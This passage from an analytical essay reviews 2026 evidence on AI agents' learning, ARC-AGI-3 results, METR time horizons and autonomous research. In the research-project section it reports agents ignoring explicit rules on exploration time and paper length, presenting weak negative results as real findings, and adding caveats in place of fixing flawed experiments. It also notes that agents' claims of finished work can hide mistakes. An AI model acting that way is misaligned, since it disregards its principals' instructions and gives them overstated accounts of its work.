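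Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues made that comparison in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026). They tested one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings: repairing a code library, managing files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and fixing database queries. They gave the agent the tasks one after another and scored its first attempts at each before it could learn from them.

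| What changed from task to task | Average success, best method |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 37.0% |
| Context only | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Keeping past attempts in the context helped far more than updating the weights. The difference between the last two rows is small enough that chance could account for much of it. Still, adding reinforcement learning raised the average under all four ways of managing the context. A few dozen tasks may also be too few to show the benefit of weight updates. On the longest series, the 44 database tasks, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as the best use of context. With only the other method of updating weights, the agent did slightly worse than with no learning.

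When the agent had past attempts in its context, it wasted less time exploring but also began submitting database queries without running them first. Reinforcement learning restored this checking, and the agent still explored less. This is some evidence that agents learn facts about their environment more easily than good habits from a record of past work.

Results from more realistic work are mixed. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights stored verdicts on their work and corrections that arrived later. With this memory, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often as with a fixed library of reference material, and the memory led to success on 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The harder *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task consists of five assignments in the same job, and an agent has to pass one assignment to reach the next.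 Even with feedback and a second try, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. An agent might fail an assignment because it forgot something or because the assignment was too difficult, so these figures are better evidence of how reliable the agents are than of how much they learn.

### People and agents learning the same thing

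Li and colleagues had college students and AI agents play the same 20 text games, most for five rounds and the hardest for ten. The rules were hidden and sometimes perverse. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't.

| Player | Best score | Improvement from early to late rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average student | 43.6 | +10.4 |
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | +21.6 |
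| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory between rounds | 53.4 | −5.1 |

The top students' scores aren't directly comparable with the agents', because Li and colleagues picked the top student separately for each game, from 21 to 30 players, but averaged the agents' scores over three runs. The agents in Claude Code could also write and run programs, which the students weren't allowed to do. Still, the best agent finished far ahead of the average student, and comparison with the version without memory shows that its improvement came from remembering earlier rounds.

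The best students were more willing than a group of Opus 5 agents to try something different. After a drop in score, the top three students in a game set a new personal best in the next round 33 per cent of the time (13 of 39 cases), against 22 per cent for the agents. The student sample is small, so this is only suggestive.

Some agents also learned the wrong lesson from a success. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, an agent using GPT-5 Mini kept serving whatever was first on the menu, while one using Opus 5 worked out which qualities the king liked and could use that to choose from new menus. Across the games, most models improved more slowly when the characters or layouts changed between rounds, even though the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.9 points a round to 2.2, but Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5.

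*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared groups of people with groups of language models in a game where each player had to adjust to partners it couldn't see. Over ten games, the human groups improved, while the language model groups mostly stayed at the same level or got worse. An agent that learns the rules of a fixed world may be much worse at learning how its partners behave.

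None of this is the same as learning a job. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) comes a little closer by simulating a trainee's workplace tasks. On the hard tasks, GPT-4o gained only 0.04 from repeated attempts to improve itself, whereas hints from a human raised its score from 0.24 to 0.83. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the comparison included no human trainees. A better study would follow new employees and agents through the same months of work, but nobody seems to have published one.

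### Patel's argument from pre-built skills

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) pointed out that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, because an employee who needs new software just learns it. If models weren't about to learn that way, he argued, then artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI able to automate about 95 per cent of knowledge work, wasn't close.

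Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that it's not worth building a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, when a new colleague would learn the work from a few explanations and some practice.

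The inference from spending is weak, because doctors learn a great deal on the job and society still pays for medical schools. A company that can copy a skill into every running model has even more reason to teach it once, in advance. Patel anticipates this reply and accepts it for common tools like browsers, but he answers that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, which AI systems have no robust and efficient way to pick up. This is a better argument, but it depends on how well agents learn such local knowledge rather than on what companies spend. Experiments can measure that learning directly, and in those from 2026, agents learned local knowledge to a useful but limited extent.

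A reader comment below the post offers other answers. One is that practice in enough different environments might produce a general skill of figuring out new situations and taking notes, so that learning in context would achieve most of what Patel wants. Another is to judge the whole population of agents instead of a single one. Thousands of copies could collect experience, build their own practice environments and retrain the shared model. Together they might learn a new job sooner than a person, even if they needed a thousand times as much data. The commenter admits that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send each copy into a different war. It also wouldn't help much with the biologist's slides if only her laboratory prepares them that way.

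The commenter also predicts that AI systems will speed up research until somebody finds a better way to learn. Patel thinks it very implausible that systems that lack a child's ability to learn will discover how to build that ability. The commenter replies that the systems only have to speed up the work human researchers already do. Patel expects gradual progress, with human-level learning on the job perhaps five to ten years after a first version.

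Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment gives Patel some support. Their agent could update its weights by reinforcement learning because every setting came with an automatic grader. Laboratories and warehouses usually don't have one, and building one is the kind of custom work Patel complained about.

### How much of the limit comes from fixed weights?

A frozen network learns essentially nothing after deployment, but the better agents built around one do learn. Part of Dupoux and colleagues' criticism still applies to these agents, because engineers decide most of how they learn. *Continual Learning Exam* sorts learners into five tiers. In the lowest, preset rules determine what the agent keeps and when it updates. In the next, the agent makes those decisions itself while working on tasks that people give it. The paper places systems such as Codex and Claude Cowork in the lowest tier, with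 signs of the second.

Giving the model more control seems to help. Li and colleagues compared several memory methods that follow preset steps with OpenCode, a harness that lets the model choose when to review earlier feedback, run a calculation or check a plan. With the model Kimi K3, OpenCode's average best score was 68.5, compared with 63.3 for the best preset method. OpenCode also differs in other ways, so the added control may not explain the whole gap. Still, an ordinary language model made some of the choices that Dupoux and colleagues assign to System M, without a separate controller. It didn't choose what to train on, which is the larger part of what Dupoux and colleagues want.

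Whole systems also have yet to show that they can keep learning when their experience isn't divided into tasks for them. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) proposes that a continual learner should learn throughout one uninterrupted life, in which nothing announces a new task or undoes its mistakes. Human employees learn under these conditions. The experiments with agents divide the work into separate tasks, assignments or rounds, and most include no more than a few dozen.

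Changing the weights probably matters most for skills that people can't put into words, like sensing from the look of a page that a tired clerk has miscounted. An agent with frozen weights might manage this if its context held enough old pages, each marked with the errors later found in it. But it would have to process those pages again in every new session, whereas an experienced clerk doesn't need to reread them.

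## Can they work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar world?

ARC-AGI-3 was the main test in 2026 of whether AI systems can learn a task that nobody has explained to them. It is a set of 135 small video games that come with no instructions. François Chollet designed it for the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. Its two predecessors used still puzzles, but in these games the player has to act to find anything out. The best AI models scored below 1 per cent when the foundation released the games in March, and the best score had reached 100 per cent by November.

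### What a player sees

The foundation describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which a model receives as text. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes a move. The grid changes only in response to these actions. The games rely only on the sort of knowledge that psychologists such as Spelke attribute to infants: objects persist and collide, things fall, and some things pursue goals. They use no words, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go".

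The designers don't tell the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply. The player can tell when a level has ended. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves occasionally solve it, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

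In the public game cd82, for example, the screen shows a container, and there is a pattern in the top left corner. One key turns the container. Another dips it in paint, and the way the container is facing determines which side gets the colour. A player who has tried both keys knows what they do, but still has to guess that the pattern is a target to reproduce by turning and dipping in the right order. If the level ends when the player reproduces the pattern, the guess was probably right and is worth trying again on the next level.

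Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The other 110 are private, and the foundation made them harder, with mostly different mechanics. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 of these private games.

### How people set the standard

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid each person $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at a game, normally limited to about 20 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two out of about ten people finished every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it.

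A model's score on a level is then

level score = (baseline moves ÷ model's moves)²

A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 per cent. One that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent, but the foundation stops a model at five times the baseline. Later levels count for more, so a model that matches the baseline on the first of six levels and then gets stuck earns less than 5 per cent for that game. Only moves count, so thinking for longer does not lower the score.

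The foundation advertised the games as "100% solvable by humans", which is misleading because most attempts ended without the player finishing the game. The figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42 per cent. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. The foundation kept only games that some people had finished, then took its baseline from successful players. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 called this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had picked its method to get the result it wanted. That accusation is too strong, since the foundation published its selection rule.

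So "100 per cent" is what ten people can score between them, and the average person would score much lower. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, which are the easier ones. The gap between people and models in March was still very large.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

| Month (2026) | Model | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|
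| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The March figure is the best score in the paper's April revision. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September scores, which come from the same model with different software around it.

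Google and Anthropic also have models near the top. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, both from November, but doesn't specify the harness for each score. Many other models still can't play the games, and being good at still puzzles doesn't guarantee that a model can. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on the first set of still puzzles but 2.55 per cent on the games.

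### Where the early models went wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays of two models that had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. AI tools compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was to detect an effect without working out what it was for. In cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never combined the two to copy the target, and it scored zero.

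The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a wall of bricks. The models assumed from a slight visual resemblance that all the rules were the same, and wasted moves testing features of the other game. Comparing a new game with a familiar one is still a sound approach, since according to Mitchell people extend their concepts through such analogies.

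Winning a level could even reinforce a model's mistake about the rules. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, whereas GPT-5.5 more often found the right idea but didn't commit to it. In a game about mirrors, GPT-5.5 identified the reflection but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

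None of these failures came from a lack of trying. A preview contest in summer 2025 showed that a program can make some progress in these games by trying things without knowing the goal. The winner was a small image network, trained by reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58 per cent, on different games and under different rules. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the contest's time limits allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. That is enough for a program to search widely instead of understanding the game. The later scoring formula, which squares the ratio of moves and cuts players off early, makes this strategy nearly worthless.

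### What the models were allowed to remember

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, yet it scored only 7.8 per cent on games that ordinary people could play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, which left room for about forty pictures of 4,096 cells each.

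OpenAI changed two settings. One preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised a conversation that had grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

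This casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis. GPT-5.5 kept reopening settled questions, as one would expect if it was losing track of its earlier reasoning. Opus 4.7's mistakes are harder to explain this way, because it kept using the same wrong theories.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features to preserve hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Adapter, and the Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Adapter and 35.2 per cent with the Standard harness. That Adapter run should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve,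 so most of the gain presumably came from a fuller record of play.

People disagree about which score measures the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, because the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, which is still a very large improvement in the model itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet instead rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that the settings and the cost are public.

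His distinction matters because a harness can contain much of its author's reasoning. In the foundation's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one public game, but left it at 0 on another. Some later harnesses enforce checks that the models did not reliably make themselves. One called Retrodict, on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, requires the model to show that a proposed rule fits everything that has happened so far before it can use a move on that rule. If a model succeeds only with such help, whoever wrote the harness deserves some of the credit for testing the model's ideas.

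Keeping a train of thought is different, because people do it without help. A player who pauses between moves remembers what she was trying to do. She forgets most of the earlier screens but keeps the gist, roughly as compaction does. The Standard harness is less like human play, because it wipes the model's memory after every move and leaves it only its own notes. The Provider Adapter doesn't quite match human play either, since the human testers had no notepad and couldn't reread an exact record of recent moves. The Adapter score still seems the better measure of whether an AI system can find its way in an unfamiliar world. The Standard score is more useful for comparing different companies' models and for seeing how well a model chooses what to write down.

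### What the successful models did

Astra made up a compact shorthand resembling algebra for each game. One of the notes that ARC Prize quotes recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Others listed the lengths of several moving parts and the order in which to change them. In a separate test that let it write programs, Astra built a maze solver for a game with guards. It then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 didn't make this kind of comparison in ka59, where nothing prompted it to check why it had won.

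With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) raises the question of whether a player succeeds at these games by revising its ideas in response to evidence or just by continuing to search. The low move counts are useful evidence on this, because a player that needs half the usual number of moves can't be relying on blind trial and error on the board. It may still be testing hundreds of possible rules internally between moves, but that also describes some human thinking.

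Comparing the number of moves slightly favours the models. The testers earned $5 for finishing a game and nothing extra for using fewer moves, and pressing a key is quicker than thinking, so it made sense for a person in a hurry to waste moves. The models weren't told how the scoring worked either, but they had no reason to hurry. The foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost roughly $340 per game.

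Li and colleagues gave students and AI agents text games with hidden rules. Even without memory between rounds, Claude Opus 5 had a higher best score than the average student, though it was well behind the top students. A best score over several rounds depends on luck as well as insight, but the results give some independent support to what the grid games suggest, that a leading model can work out a small unfamiliar world at least as well as an average adult.

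### Could the models have practised?

The format of the private games has been public since March 2026, so a developer could have generated thousands of similar games and trained a model on them. The foundation warns about this in its paper and argues that it probably happened, deliberately or not, with the earlier static puzzles. Those puzzles represent colours by numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

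Nobody outside the companies can check whether the same thing happened with the games. But practice may not explain everything, because the designers tried to make each game unlike the others, partly by testing whether a single short program could solve two of them. Models also do well at games in other formats. OpenAI points to GPT-5.6 Sol beating a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel and its cards explain in words what they do, which weakens this evidence.

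Even if a company trained its model on a million similar games, the model would have learned something general, because the private games still differ from the ones it practised on. A person who has played video games since childhood has had practice too. But the model's skill might extend only to turn-based puzzles on a coloured grid. Testing this would require a format that nobody had published before the day of the test, and a new group of people for comparison.

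### What kind of autonomy this is

Even on the most suspicious reading, the results are evidence against the view that a trained network can't work out the rules or goal of a situation without being told. The leading systems do this in these games without any change to their weights. Working out rules and goals was one of the four abilities in the lower limit, and the moderate version of the claim now looks wrong about that ability on short, self-contained problems.

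However, the games are easier for the player than offices and laboratories in several ways. Each game has a solution, and testers have confirmed that people can find it. The levels come in a helpful order, and completing one clearly signals success. The same action in the same state always has the same result. The player can restart a level after a mistake, and half of all human attempts lasted less than eight minutes. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the "complexity and open-endedness of the real world", and it doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

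The foundation's paper is less careful about goals. It describes one of the abilities under test as deciding what to aim for on the basis of the agent's "own intrinsic drive", but the instructions state that the model's goal is to win. The model has to work out which outcome the designer counted as winning, much as a new employee has to work out what a manager's vague instructions mean. That takes skill, but it is much easier than deciding what is worth doing when no designer has chosen the answer in advance. A warehouse agent with this ability could probably work out the purpose of an unfamiliar ledger, but the ability wouldn't lead it to investigate blank lines that nobody has complained about.

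## How much of a long piece of work can AI agents direct themselves?

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are short, and finishing a level confirms that the player has done the right thing. Converting forty years of warehouse ledgers would take weeks, with no such confirmation that a page had been converted correctly.

A clerk in charge of that job would carry out a plan line by line, and correct the plan when she discovered that a blank can mean two things. She or her manager would also choose this job over others before she started, and judge at the end whether the new ledgers were good enough to use. An agent may be excellent at carrying out a plan and poor at the other three tasks, so what a measurement shows about self-direction depends on which tasks it covers.

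### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is normally the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Each agent then tries every task about six times, and software scores the results.

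Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results, which one can write as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls off. A program looks for the values of h and k that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Suppose it settles on h = 2 hours and k = 1. The agent's chances are then:

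- 30-minute task: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 80%
- 2-hour task: 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%
- 8-hour task: 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%

This agent has a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and an 80 per cent horizon of only thirty minutes.

An AI agent's time horizon measures how hard a task it can complete, judged by how long the task would take a person. People often confuse this with how long the agent can run by itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours, building an office chat app like Slack. A few months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the longest horizon METR had measured by January at about five hours. The two figures are compatible because an agent can run for days on a job and still fail at most tasks that would take a person one day.

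METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. So a long horizon requires an agent to correct its plan as well as carry it out.

An agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, doesn't show how much it corrected its own mistakes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple model in which an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, with length measured by the time a human would need. Under this model, an agent with a two-hour half-life would have a 25 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task and about a 6 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one.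 The risk per minute falls if the agent makes fewer serious mistakes or repairs more of them. Either change would lengthen the horizon, but only the second would mean the agent had become better at directing itself.

### From minutes to at least 16 hours

Most of the figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The dates are release dates, except for Claude Mythos Preview, where the date is when METR published its estimate (May 2026).

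| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks, and in March she wrote that her forecasts already looked much too conservative.

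An employer would probably want more than a 50 per cent chance of success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80 per cent horizon for Mythos Preview as about four hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a manager can learn to tell these tasks apart, the agent is more useful than its average success rate suggests.

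The newest figures are imprecise. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. To find the point where a model starts to fail, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for it, but Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest in the set. Cotra adds that the set has few very long tasks and that METR more often had to guess how long those would take people. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

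The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress since late 2024 more impressive, because it came in the range where longer tasks are harder.

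METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

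Ruthenis, who thought that language models lacked even the beginnings of agency, expected each generation to manage only somewhat longer tasks. The length of tasks they could manage rose from 40 minutes to at least 16 hours in seventeen months. Even though the last figure is rough, this seems a larger increase than Ruthenis expected.

### How much help agents need at work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that software can check. The professionals METR timed were also new to each project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but would perhaps take someone who knows the code much less. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when the work was scored as a whole.

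In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists further differences between METR's tasks and real work, all of which METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no other people or agents, limited resources seldom matter, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since many knowledge workers spend their days debugging. But he is right that automatic scoring leaves little room for the agent to decide what a good result would be.

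Records from AI companies give some idea of how agents perform on tasks that people set for their own purposes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to examine tasks that researchers gave to coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person, whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone intervened. More than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

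This figure counts only successes, so it doesn't show how often agents fail without help. It also doesn't distinguish between a researcher who helped a failing agent and one who changed her mind about what she wanted. It relies on a classifier and covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. Still, an agent that needs someone to step in during half of its successes isn't directing the work alone.

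The proportion of tasks that agents complete alone is rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that between March and October it rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring model training but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs a finished model. Some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. An agent's report that it has finished is also not enough to show that the work is sound. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

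Naam used the company data to estimate an 80 per cent horizon for real work. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's curve to the newest models gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR timed generally skilled people, and Naam reports that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times, probably because real requests are messy.

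Models newer than last summer's have also fallen short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including two of the strongest available in November, on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

### Two research projects, from question to paper

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of where agents go wrong in long work. It tested agents on the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent had to write a paper good enough for such a conference, with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors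 then reviewed the agents' papers.

Claude Opus 4.8, running in a harness called OpenClaw, did all the engineering without human help. It built datasets, ran experiments and wrote up the results. The researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. Originality was the highest-scoring category for one paper (3 out of 4) and tied for highest for the other (2 out of 4). The reviewers complained more about unprincipled data choices, confusing writing and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

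Given the question, the agents proposed lines of work that closely resembled the authors' own, so choosing a direction wasn't the main problem either. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

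The agents were instructed to get reviews from other AI tools, and over dozens of rounds of revision their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments. An agent that converted the ledgers this way would learn that a blank line can mean two things, add a footnote saying so, and keep converting them as before. Noticing an error and recovering from it are evidently separate skills, and these agents were much better at noticing.

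The agents also rushed through their early exploration and finished with over half of the money unspent and hours left. They ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Few of METR's tasks depend on how a limited resource is used, so they would largely fail to reveal this sort of failure.

The reviews of two papers are limited evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers and found that about half of the accepted ones would have been rejected on a second run. But scores of 1 and 2 from confident reviewers are far from the borderline.

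A comparison with people is missing. The original researchers spent months on these questions, and a good researcher with six days might also have produced a paper that deserved rejection. But she probably wouldn't have stopped early, with most of her budget left, after being told repeatedly that the paper wasn't good enough.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures. Nearly all of them appeared again. Stronger models have come out since, but nobody seems to have published the same test with them.

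### Who chooses the question and judges the answer

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Humans still supervised the work counted as led by Claude, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. If the ratings are right, agents took charge of a good deal of work in six months. But an agent can lead a project that a person chose, so the increase doesn't mean that Claude decided which projects were needed.

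Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded in November that, judging by test scores, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. But AI can speed up a laboratory by assisting its researchers, without directing the work itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people were in control and that most of the acceleration came from AI used as a research assistant. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

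Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that critics worry METR can't act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

At OpenAI, people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. In its September report, the company sorted its agents' text by type of research work and found that only a tiny share was high-level planning. But the amount of text is an imperfect measure of how much planning agents do, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while a program might take thousands of lines.

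The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), summarises interviews with OpenAI researchers about the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Those working on the first stage had developed some solutions with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff also thought they were still better than AI at picking promising directions, though one wasn't at all sure this would last long. Researchers have an interest in believing their judgment is irreplaceable, but they also see more of these agents than anyone else does.

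METR tested judgment more directly in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its employees considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely cause, according to Newsroom America, which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when nobody can quickly tell whether a choice was good. If this is right, agents judge poorly because they have had little training in judgment, which is a limit of current training methods and not of neural networks in general.

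When an experiment is scored automatically, the agent has little need to judge results and mainly has to come up with ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes such an experiment, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR let six models try to speed up a version that was close to the record, spending up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

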